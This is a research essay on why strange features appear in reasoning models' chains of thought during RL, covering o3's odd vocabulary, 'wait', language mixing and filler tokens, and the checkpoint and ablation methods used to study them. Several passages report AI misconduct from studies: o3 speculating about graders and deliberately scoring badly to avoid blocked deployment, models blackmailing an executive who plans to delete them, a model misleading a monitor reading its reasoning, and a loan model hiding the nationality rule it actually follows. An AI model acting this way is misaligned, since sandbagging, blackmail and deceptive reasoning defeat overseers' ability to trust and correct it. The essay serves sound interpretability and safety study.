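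Neither comparison includes o3, because outsiders can't access its raw reasoning. In the published transcripts, o3's reasoning is considerably stranger than that of R1, Qwen or Gemini. nostalgebraist says a typical o3 CoT on a GPQA question starts in odd but readable language and soon reaches "vantage parted illusions land". Before the rerun, Jose told a reader of 1a3orn's essay that R1 and xAI's Grok 4 also had strange reasoning, and that QwQ was a milder case.

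The other capable models whose reasoning outsiders can read have not drifted as far as o3, which suggests that outcome-based RL does not inevitably make reasoning illegible. However, their developers may have prevented the drift. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language. The evidence from Claude is even harder to interpret. Anthropic has reportedly said that it stopped applying RL directly to its models' reasoning text with Claude 4.5, but still started the newer models on reasoning from older ones. Claude's readable CoTs might therefore result from a good starting point or from training on the CoT, so they can't serve as an untouched control for o3.

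Comparing models from one company avoids some of these differences. In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, OpenAI cites Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. That is about one token in 180, up from one in 6,000 or 8,000.

GPT-5.3-Codex can't have inherited this rate from the models before it, so something in its own training probably raised it. According to Apollo, the foreign words often make sense as replacements for English ones, which suggests that they keep their meanings. Apollo also reports that they are more common when the reasoning has degraded into repetitive loops. This suggests that the switching is a symptom of something going wrong rather than a useful technique, although a model might also switch languages to get out of a loop.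 Knowing what changed in training would make this comparison most useful, but OpenAI doesn't say.

### Why related models don't count separately

Models that inherited a quirk from the same source count as one case, just as cave fish descended from one blind ancestor count as one case of lost sight. Such inheritance is common because developers often train new models on text generated by older ones, including other companies' models.

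GPT-5's reasoning contains "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", just like o3's, and METR found "illusions" in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as well. Solving problems doesn't require the word "marinade", so o3 and GPT-5 are very unlikely to have started using it independently. OpenAI hasn't published the details, but outside researchers have proposed that the models share a pretrained base model, or that OpenAI trained the later ones on reasoning from o3. Under either explanation, these shared words are good evidence that the quirk has a common origin, but almost no evidence that it is useful. 1a3orn accordingly treats the strange language of o3 and its successors as one case.

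Jose's 14 models also overlap, since they include R1, R1-Zero and several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. R1-Zero averaged 4.59 for illegibility, R1 4.30 and the smaller models about 3.3. Even if the server had been flawless, these scores would not be independent evidence that RL produces illegible text.

Wang and colleagues measured how this kind of copying affects language mixing. They used the logic puzzles in six languages to compare three models trained on R1's reasoning with the models DeepSeek had started from.

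| Starting model | Mixing entropy before | After training on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Mixing increased in all three. A survey that counted them as new cases of a quirk emerging in training would count R1's influence three times.

But simple inheritance doesn't fully explain these numbers, because R1's own entropy was only 0.15, lower than that of any model trained on its text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training text was mostly in English and Chinese. The new models may have learned to reason in those two languages and then switched to them when asked a question in Arabic or French. Mixing would then be a by-product of the languages in the training text, whether or not R1 mixed them much within it.

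The best candidate for a second, independent case of gibberish is Meta's Code World Model, whose developers saw gibberish increase late in RL. The model comes from a different company and doesn't seem to use o3's vocabulary. It would be an independent case if Meta's developers didn't start it on reasoning that already contained gibberish. Unless we know where each model's starting reasoning came from, we can't learn much about what RL does by default from counting strange or normal models.

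Even several independent cases would not show whether a quirk has a function. If unrelated models all began repeating words, the cause would probably be something they had in common, such as outcome-based RL or the tendency to repeat that language models acquire in pretraining, but the repetition might or might not help them.

### Human text as the ancestor

Researchers can also compare a model's reasoning with the human writing it learned from. If people already write in a certain odd way, the model could have learned it from them. 1a3orn made this comparison for DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training penalised long reasoning and rewarded keeping to one language.

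The model worked on puzzles about the order of events with animal names. 1a3orn could generate an unlimited number of these, and they were almost certainly new to the model. Early in a CoT it wrote mostly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animal names to abbreviations such as "Dg" and "Fs". It also occasionally used a Chinese phrase such as 至少 ("at least"). This looks like the beginning of a compact private language, developed because long reasoning reduced its reward.

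The abbreviations often don't save tokens, though such a language should at least do that. "Dog" and "Fish" are common enough to be one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. "Cat" and "Ct" both take one. One passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full.

By the optimal-design standard, then, these abbreviations are a poor adaptation for brevity. They make more sense as an imitation of people, who save effort by writing fewer letters. 1a3orn concludes that the model was drawing on human notes from its pretraining data. However, the count covers only the abbreviations in one passage, not the clipped grammar. Leaving out a verb usually saves a token, so the length penalty may well have favoured the terse style. The model may have picked up the useless abbreviations along with that style, because people who write tersely also abbreviate.

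A Chinese example is a clearer clue. Another reader noticed that the model had written 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*, and many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the error from people's writing.

This is good evidence about the origin of V3.2's shorthand, but it doesn't extend to o3. People don't write "disclaim disclaim" in their notes, and 1a3orn treats the weirdness of OpenAI's models as a separate phenomenon. The word "overshadow" came from human text, but that doesn't explain why it appears thousands of times more often than normal.

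If the shorthand came from human notes, V3.2 might have used it just as often before RL, or RL might have turned a rare style into its usual one because terse reasoning earned more reward. The finished model's CoTs would look the same either way, so we would need checkpoints from before and during RL to tell which happened.

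## Developmental evidence: following a feature through training

Researchers with access to a model's checkpoints can give every saved copy the same problems and see when a feature appeared. At each checkpoint, they need to measure how often the model writes the feature and how much the feature raises its chance of earning the reward. To measure the effect on reward, they can stop the model where the feature might come next, let it continue many times with the feature and many times without it, and compare how often it earns the reward.

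If a phrase was already helping when it began to spread, that may be why it spread, but if it was common long before it helped, something else made it common.

| Category | How often the feature appears | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Rises while the feature helps | Positive from the start of the rise |
| By-product | Rises and falls with whatever produces it | Zero or slightly negative |
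| Exaptation | Present before it helps, and may rise afterwards | Zero for the new use at first, then positive |
| Vestige | Rises, then stays level or slowly fades | Positive early on, then close to zero |

A feature's rising frequency during training is weak evidence for how to classify it, because an adaptation, a by-product and a newly useful exaptation can all become more common. Most published studies report only word counts, because measuring the words' effect requires running the model many more times.

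The checkpoints also have to start early enough. Someone who tested only the later ones would mistake a vestige for a by-product, because the vestige would already have stopped helping.

### "Wait" usually comes from training data

DeepSeek-AI presented the word "wait" as part of what R1-Zero discovered during RL. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and R1-Zero's responses suddenly got longer. Longer responses have room for more of every word, so the raw count of "wait" could jump even if the model was no more likely to write it at any given point.

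The base model also had the habit before any RL. Liu and colleagues, who identified GRPO's length bias, gave it 500 maths questions and found "wait" and "aha" in its responses. It may have learned them from other models' text, since DeepSeek-AI says that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. After pretraining, the model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After midtraining, which included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times as high. RL applied directly to the finished base model then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7, an increase of about two and a half times.

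They also examined 18 models that they or other groups had trained with RL from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, so RL can evidently produce large gains without the word.

To find out what the word signalled, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly finished solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. They summarised the results with a standard measure of how well an alarm separates two situations:

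d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means the alarm is useless.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

"Wait" was already a rough sign of errors before RL and became a better one, although it also appeared more often when nothing was wrong. This fits an adaptation better than an accident. However, the test only shows where the model writes "wait". Testing whether writing it leads to more right answers would require removing or inserting the word.

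Another experiment is strong evidence that the word isn't generally necessary. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions full of the word, after which the model wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 more steps of training with their own version of GRPO, the model didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

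"Wait" still all but disappeared when the researchers raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. Under the original limit, nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had run too long and received no reward, so RL might have removed the word just by favouring shorter responses. The researchers' method also failed to increase "wait" when they started from the OLMo-3 base model, even though the developers' own RL had multiplied it from the same starting point. Whether RL favours "wait" therefore depends on the training details as well as on how the model wrote before RL.

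### A direction in the base model with a new effect

The best candidate for an exaptation is in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces at each token. Researchers can look for a direction, a pattern of changes to those numbers, that goes with some behaviour. They can then add the pattern while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour becomes more common.

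Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction that makes a model backtrack, or abandon one line of reasoning and try another. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, and a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The fine-tuned model wrote CoTs for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then calculated:

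v = average activations shortly before backtracking − average activations overall

"Shortly before" meant about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They calculated *v* once from the fine-tuned model's activations and once from the base model's activations on the same text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated directions score close to 0.

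When the researchers added either direction at layer 10 of 32, the fine-tuned model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. So the base model already had a pattern that distinguished the text before a backtrack from other text, but only the fine-tuned model used it to start backtracking.

Ward and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. The direction from the base model didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" at the output. Steering with directions for other activities, such as deduction, had a much weaker effect. Random noise made "wait" noticeably more common, but by less than the backtracking direction did.

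Counting "wait" and "hmm" is a crude way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o labeled 63% of the sentences containing these words as backtracking without steering, but only 48% under strong steering. Some of the extra "waits" may therefore be hesitation without backtracking, although the researchers' own reading put the share of real backtracking at about 83%. They also found the direction active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and missing in some where it did. They think the direction is one of several signals involved. They studied only one pair of models.

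The direction fits Gould and Vrba's definition of an exaptation because it existed before the fine-tuning and has a new effect after it. Nobody knows what it did in the base model. It is an exaptation from an adaptation if it helped to predict the next word, perhaps by representing doubt, and an exaptation from a by-product if it did nothing. Either way, the connection between the direction and backtracking appears to be new. The direction and this connection resemble the black heron's wing, which is an exaptation, and its fishing posture, which is an adaptation.

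An exaptation has to be useful now, which is a harder part of the definition to satisfy. This fine-tuning rewarded the model for imitating R1's text, whether or not backtracking led to right answers. The direction is clearly useful for imitating R1, but calling it an exaptation for solving problems would require evidence that this model solves more of them when it backtracks. Checkpoints saved during the fine-tuning could show when steering began to work and whether the direction changed afterwards to suit its new role.

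### Language mixing under RL and under a penalty

R1-Zero's pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English, which would explain why the model could mix languages. But a fixed habit from pretraining shouldn't grow during RL, and language mixing did grow in an experiment by DeepSeek. The company ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without a reward for language consistency. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, while the reward kept consistency stable.

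The performance drop that people often cite as evidence that mixing helps R1 also comes from this small model. The consistency reward made little difference to its maths scores and slightly lowered its coding score. The lower coding score may result from how DeepSeek designed the reward. DeepSeek added the consistency reward to the accuracy reward, so if every response in a group was wrong, training favoured the wrong answers that kept to one language.

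*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a series of Nvidia reasoning models, describes a clearer case of this problem. The developers found that giving a reward of −1 to any response that mixed languages hurt coding performance. Suppose a group contains 12 wrong answers in one language, with a reward of 0, and 4 right answers that mix languages, with a reward of −1. Under GRPO, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the right ones get −1.73, so the model learns to write wrong answers. The developers switched to a reward of 0 for mixing, which would give all 16 responses the same reward, so this group would leave the model unchanged. A penalty can therefore damage performance even if the feature it punishes is useless.

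Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, argue that mixing languages helps reasoning. They gave the same 500 maths problems in Chinese to models from several stages of training. Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages on 14.8% of the problems, its chat version on 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model trained with RL, on 77.4%. These models differ in more than RL, so the researchers call their conclusion about RL's role preliminary.

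Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints from the RL training of Tina, a small model. Mixing increased steadily, and responses that mixed languages did better than the others in their group. They conclude that GRPO reinforced mixing because it was associated with higher rewards. But mixing, like the useless stumble, could correlate with success only because it tends to follow good reasoning. Mixing itself helps only if switching languages at a particular point does better than carrying on in the same language.

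They made that comparison in the finished QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking or forcing a single switch and letting the model complete its answer. Some switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the reverse. They then trained a small program to predict which switches would help and used it to control the model. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 points on the original problems and 2.9 on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, but the gains varied a lot between repetitions.

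Blocking all switches gave mixed results. When the model had to answer Chinese questions entirely in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the original problems but rose on the exam questions. The researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens can itself do harm. Mixing seems useful in some places and harmful in others, but nobody has shown that it was already useful when it began to increase. Running the single-switch test on Tina's checkpoints would be a direct way to find out.

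Li and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero on only 10.9%. This is surprising because DeepSeek had introduced the consistency reward in response to R1-Zero's language mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because they always took the model's most probable token instead of sampling. They also accessed these models through OpenRouter, the service behind the unreliable results for R1's illegibility, so a server problem is possible.

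### Gibberish that fell and then rose

According to *CWM*, the gibberish in Meta's Code World Model declined early in RL and then increased, especially in software engineering tasks where the model ran commands and edited files as an agent. These tasks could last up to 128 rounds and 131,000 tokens, with a single reward at the end. Useless tokens should get the noisiest updates in tasks like this, because one success or failure affects so much text.

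Meta had removed GRPO's division by response length, so the length bias can't have caused the increase. The company had also dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so there was less to keep the wording from drifting.

The model may have inherited some of its gibberish from the text it was fine-tuned on. Before RL, the developers fine-tuned it on two public collections of reasoning written by R1 and on software engineering runs from its own earlier versions. They produced these runs over three main rounds, each time training with RL, selecting good runs and fine-tuning on them. They favoured runs that passed all the hidden tests and had no tool-use errors. A run with some gibberish in it could have met those conditions, and the next version would then have learned to imitate the gibberish.

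Meta discarded any run containing a token that was both rare in general and extremely unlikely at that point, with a probability below about one in a million. This stopped the increase. If the gibberish had helped the model, discarding it should have made the model worse at those tasks, but Meta doesn't compare performance with and without the filter. The fall and later rise could mean that useless text spread by chance, or that text that was harmful at first became useful.

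### How o3's vocabulary changed

OpenAI and Apollo compared checkpoints from part of o3's capabilities RL, which rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks and came before any safety training. They reported in an appendix to their 2025 scheming study that unusual terms became more common during this stage.

In their later study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined what the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to in five tests of the model's honesty and cooperation. Early in capabilities RL, the model rarely used these words. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the test's fictional scenario, such as whatever might be grading the model. This is good evidence of semantic drift because the study tracked both how often the words appeared and what they meant.

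Schoen later gave another example in an online discussion. The model began to write "autop", apparently as a general term for the software that runs and grades its tests. Schoen reported that the word's frequency started near zero and rose significantly during capabilities RL, but gave no figures. Schoen guesses that the word comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically.

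The well-known loops, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", seem to have a different history. Schoen wrote in another online comment that they came almost entirely from the safety training that followed capabilities RL, and that this was a surprise. According to Schoen, the safety training included fine-tuning on the text of CoTs, and the loops were fairly rare before it. This is Schoen's impression from reading transcripts, and OpenAI and Apollo have not published loop counts for each checkpoint.

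Published transcripts from late in capabilities RL are consistent with it. They already contain the odd words, in phrases such as "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and "(makes illusions)", but a reader can more or less follow the sentences.

If Schoen is right, the odd vocabulary and the loops need separate explanations. 1a3orn's account, in which useless words spread because they accompany success in RL, then can't be the main reason for the loops, which look more like a by-product of safety training. Perhaps o3 had learned one way of reasoning in capabilities RL and another in safety training, and the two conflicted, which is another of 1a3orn's explanations. This conflict would be easier to assess if OpenAI reported whether the loops appeared as soon as the fine-tuning on CoTs began.

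People disagree about how much this should change our view of what RL does. Schoen thinks it strengthens the case that RL causes semantic drift by default, since the drift appeared without any safety training. nostalgebraist accepts that RL probably didn't cause the loops, but points out that even the earlier o3 is harder to read than other companies' models. On that view, something specific to OpenAI's training may have caused the drift too.

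### Reasoning about the grader

Many of o3's new terms appear when it is metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it has been given. In one test, the model was asked to fix an unfixable fault, and it speculated about "hidden tests" that might run after it submitted its work.

Metagaming became more common during capabilities RL, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. One specific kind of metagaming, in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses in the alignment tests, although this stage of training included no such tests. It stayed at zero in the engineering tasks, so the model wasn't making the remark everywhere.

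Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify safety records, metagaming rose steadily while the CoTs stayed about the same length. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it directly. OpenAI suggests that the model's tendency to bring up the subject changed more than its ability to recognise a test.

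The researchers suspect that metagaming spread because thinking about how a task is graded helps the model earn reward. This is plausible, and it would make metagaming an adaptation. The model rarely managed to cheat on its training tasks during this period, so any benefit probably came from something more ordinary, such as guessing what a hidden test would check and writing code that passed it. But the published curves show only how often the model metagamed. To show that metagaming earned reward, the researchers would need to compare success on training tasks with and without it.

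Safety training had different effects in different tests. In the impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test with safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

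Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the apparent success in the last result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave honestly for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader while still acting on them. Counting words can't distinguish these explanations, because a feature can disappear from the CoT and still remain in the model.

### The missing checkpoints

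Outsiders can't run o3's checkpoints, so they depend on the measurements and transcripts that OpenAI and Apollo publish. The most useful missing data would be the frequency of "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions" after pretraining, after midtraining and at each step of safety training. This would show whether RL amplified a habit o3 already had, as it did with "wait" in OLMo-3, or created a new one.

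DeepSeek released R1-Zero and its base model, but not the checkpoints between them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether "wait" really became more common per token around step 8,000, or whether language mixing was helping R1-Zero when it began to spread. Meta did release checkpoints, but its developers had already added the filter, so outsiders can't use them to learn how gibberish would have developed without it.

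OLMo-3 is much more open, but each of its published series still comes from a single training run. If "wait" became more common in that run partly by chance, only repeated runs from the same starting point would reveal it.

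## Ablation evidence: what changes when the feature is removed

Outsiders can't replay o3's training, but they can test what a feature does now in any model they can run. They take a CoT that contains the feature, put something else in its place, let the model continue many times from each version, and compare how often it succeeds. The effect of a feature F relative to a replacement R is:

Effect(F, R) = P(success | F in place) − P(success | R in place)

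Everything before the feature stays the same. Success usually means a right answer, but it can be anything the researcher is able to score.

Small effects take many runs to measure. If the model succeeds about 80% of the time and the researcher runs 100 continuations of each version, the difference in success rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 5.7 percentage points. That is too large to reliably detect a real effect of 2 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 13,000 runs of each version.

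The size of the effect also depends on the replacement.

| Replacement | What a positive effect suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion: cut the text and close the gap | The text is better than nothing | The remaining text is unlike what the model normally continues |
| Filler: the same number of dots or numbers | The content does more than extra tokens would | The filler confuses the model |
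| Paraphrase: the same meaning in plain words | The wording matters as well as the meaning | The paraphrase lost some of the meaning |
| Truncation: stop there and demand an answer | Something from that point on matters | The cut removed other useful text |
| Resampling: let the model write that part again without the feature | The text is better than what the model would otherwise write | The new text differs in other ways too |

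If deleting an illegible passage lowers accuracy, the passage may have helped, but the model might have done just as well with plain English. Similarly, a scribbled shopping list is much better than no list, but a neat one would work at least as well. The 53% fall that Jose measured came from truncation, so it doesn't show whether legible text would have worked as well.

### When the cut itself does the damage

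During RL, a reasoning model continues text it wrote itself. If a researcher deletes a passage, a later sentence may refer to a number that no longer appears, or a section that always had text may be empty. The model can then do worse because the input is unfamiliar, even if the passage contributed nothing.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested whether a model would learn to hide its work. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, on pairs of school maths questions. The model earned reward for answering the second question and lost some if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. After training, it got 96.5% of the second questions right. Accuracy fell to 94.4% when the researchers deleted its reasoning about the first question, but putting a single random token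 in the empty space restored accuracy completely. The drop therefore came from leaving the space empty rather than from removing hidden work on the second question.

Resampling reduces this problem. The researcher has the model write again from just before the feature and keeps the versions that don't contain it. The replacement is then text the model could have written at that point. This is also the most relevant comparison for selection, because the RL update evaluates each token relative to what else the model could have written there.

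Unnatural text can hide an effect as well as create one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used another scenario in which the executive Kyle is about to delete the model. This time, company emails reveal that he is having an affair, and several downloadable models sometimes blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the models' reasoning. They wrote some by hand, copied some from other CoTs, and got the rest by resampling the model at the insertion point until it wrote a sentence with the right meaning.

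The handwritten and copied sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Models ignored about a quarter of the handwritten and copied sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. A sentence written for a particular spot is probably also more specific than a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure", so naturalness may not explain the whole difference.

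### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find which sentences in a CoT matter. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and chose ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect CoT. The CoTs averaged 144 sentences.

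For each sentence S, they ran 100 continuations with S in place and 100 from just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence T instead. T often means the same as S, which would make S look unimportant, so they used only the runs where a program judged the meanings to be different. They then calculated:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Unlike the effect formula above, it doesn't distinguish help from harm, so a sentence may count as important because it ruined the solution.

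In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts heading for an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The model's chance of eventually getting 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal first. Truncation doesn't show this jump, because a model that has to answer straight after sentence 13 hasn't done the conversion yet.

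Truncation and resampling also gave different results overall. When the researchers forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations changed the answer most. Under resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more. This is probably because a model that has settled on a calculation will usually do it even if the original sentence is removed, so a calculation may get a low resampling score even when it is essential to the answer.

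### Banning "wait"

Researchers can also ban a word while the model is writing by lowering its probability to almost zero, so the model picks another token instead. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) banned "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay" in a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. On 500 maths problems, the model's accuracy barely changed at any level of difficulty, and its responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter.

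Ding and colleagues found that wrong responses contained twice as many hesitation words, such as "wait", as right ones. Hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the mistakes. But one hesitation word can also make others more likely. When the researchers inserted one "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens.

Banning the words seems to have helped the model solve some problems and caused it to fail others, even though the average effect was near zero. Ding and colleagues attributed 86% of the model's failures without the ban to excessive reflection or running out of room, compared with only 37% with it. Since accuracy hardly changed, other kinds of failure must have become more common.

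*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) found that banning thinking tokens significantly lowered maths accuracy, while banning other tokens made little difference. But the researchers chose their tokens from points where the model's activations carried the most information about the right answer, which should favour words that matter for accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) started from the 15 most common words in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on a maths competition, and found that banning reflection words made reasoning more efficient with an acceptable trade-off. Whether thinking tokens help therefore depends partly on which words are classed as thinking tokens.

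A ban also treats different uses of a word alike. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of "wait" before and after a jump in the model's confidence in its answer. The earlier kind usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while the later kind usually introduces a check of a solution the model has already reached. Banning the later kind should do little harm on problems where the first solution was right.

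Training can even give the word a function unrelated to checking. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while misleading a second model that read its reasoning. Qwen learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. It used the word as a cue to return to its first answer, while the argument misled the second model.

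### Text that helps whatever its wording

A large drop in accuracy after a passage is deleted doesn't show that the model was using what the passage meant, because the passage might have helped just by adding tokens. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation at each token, and later tokens can use the results, so even a row of dots gives it room to calculate more before it answers.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues found that small models trained to use filler could match models that wrote out their reasoning on certain tasks. But commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary questions.

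Later models do gain from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without reasoning first. It got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Dots and lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text) worked about as well. With normal reasoning the model got 90.6%, so filler provided only about an eighth of that gain, and most of the improvement on these problems came from the content of the reasoning.

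Baherwani and colleagues tried the numbers from 1 to 100 on 13 models, and found that the benefit varied a lot with the model and the task. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
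| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The best evidence that models calculate during filler comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The researchers also gave the model sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon, and decoded its activations at the dots. The first number tended to show up early in the row of dots and the second later. The total appeared just before the answer, but only when the model got the sum right.

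To check whether the model used these values, the researchers took the stored activations at the dots in one system of equations and put them into another system with a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it matched the first system's answer exactly in only 6.4%. The activations differed between problems even though the dots looked the same.

Filler is still an imperfect control, because it can itself make a model less accurate. Using counting as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems from 53% to 32%, while repeating the question raised it to 68%. Lists of animals or colours cut another Qwen model's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the model had abandoned the short answer format and written long outputs. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*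 (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points from filler, but inserting more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt the performance of all but one of the models. If a model does worse when dots replace a passage, the dots themselves may be the cause, so it is worth trying several kinds of filler.

A gain from filler doesn't always come from extra calculation about the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests, the gain remained when they blocked the filler positions from accessing the question. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention.

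GPT-5's rows of dots may be useful filler. Brauer and colleagues showed that a model can benefit from filler it writes itself. When they instructed the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 to write 25 dots before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2%. But counting made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems. This is weak evidence against GPT-5's dots being useful, because those models had to answer without reasoning, whereas GPT-5 wrote its dots while reasoning. OpenAI could run a better test by replacing the dots in GPT-5's CoTs with resampled text.

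### When a backup hides the function

Geneticists often disable a gene and find that the animal looks normal, because another gene does the same work. Mice that lack only the gene *MyoD* or only the gene *Myf5* have fairly normal muscles, but mice that lack both form hardly any skeletal muscle. Someone who disabled the genes one at a time might conclude that neither was important for making muscle.

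The same thing can happen with a CoT. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, a rule the prompt didn't mention. After training, the model followed the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but its reasoning cited factors like income, age and employment, and never gave nationality as a reason. For two otherwise identical applicants who spent $1,090 a year more than they earned, it treated the deficit as a minor concern for the Canadian and a high risk for the American. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning post-hoc rationalization.

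Biddulph predicted that the model no longer needed its reasoning, and Arditi tested this by making it answer immediately. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports that it still followed the rule on 73.6% of applications, or 81.3% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and attributed the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar situation. The difference between the prompts partly supports that explanation, since changing the instructions recovered nearly 8 points. But about half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%. The model's lead over guessing fell from 49.5 points to 23.6 or 31.3, so by this measure it kept only about half to two-thirds of its ability.

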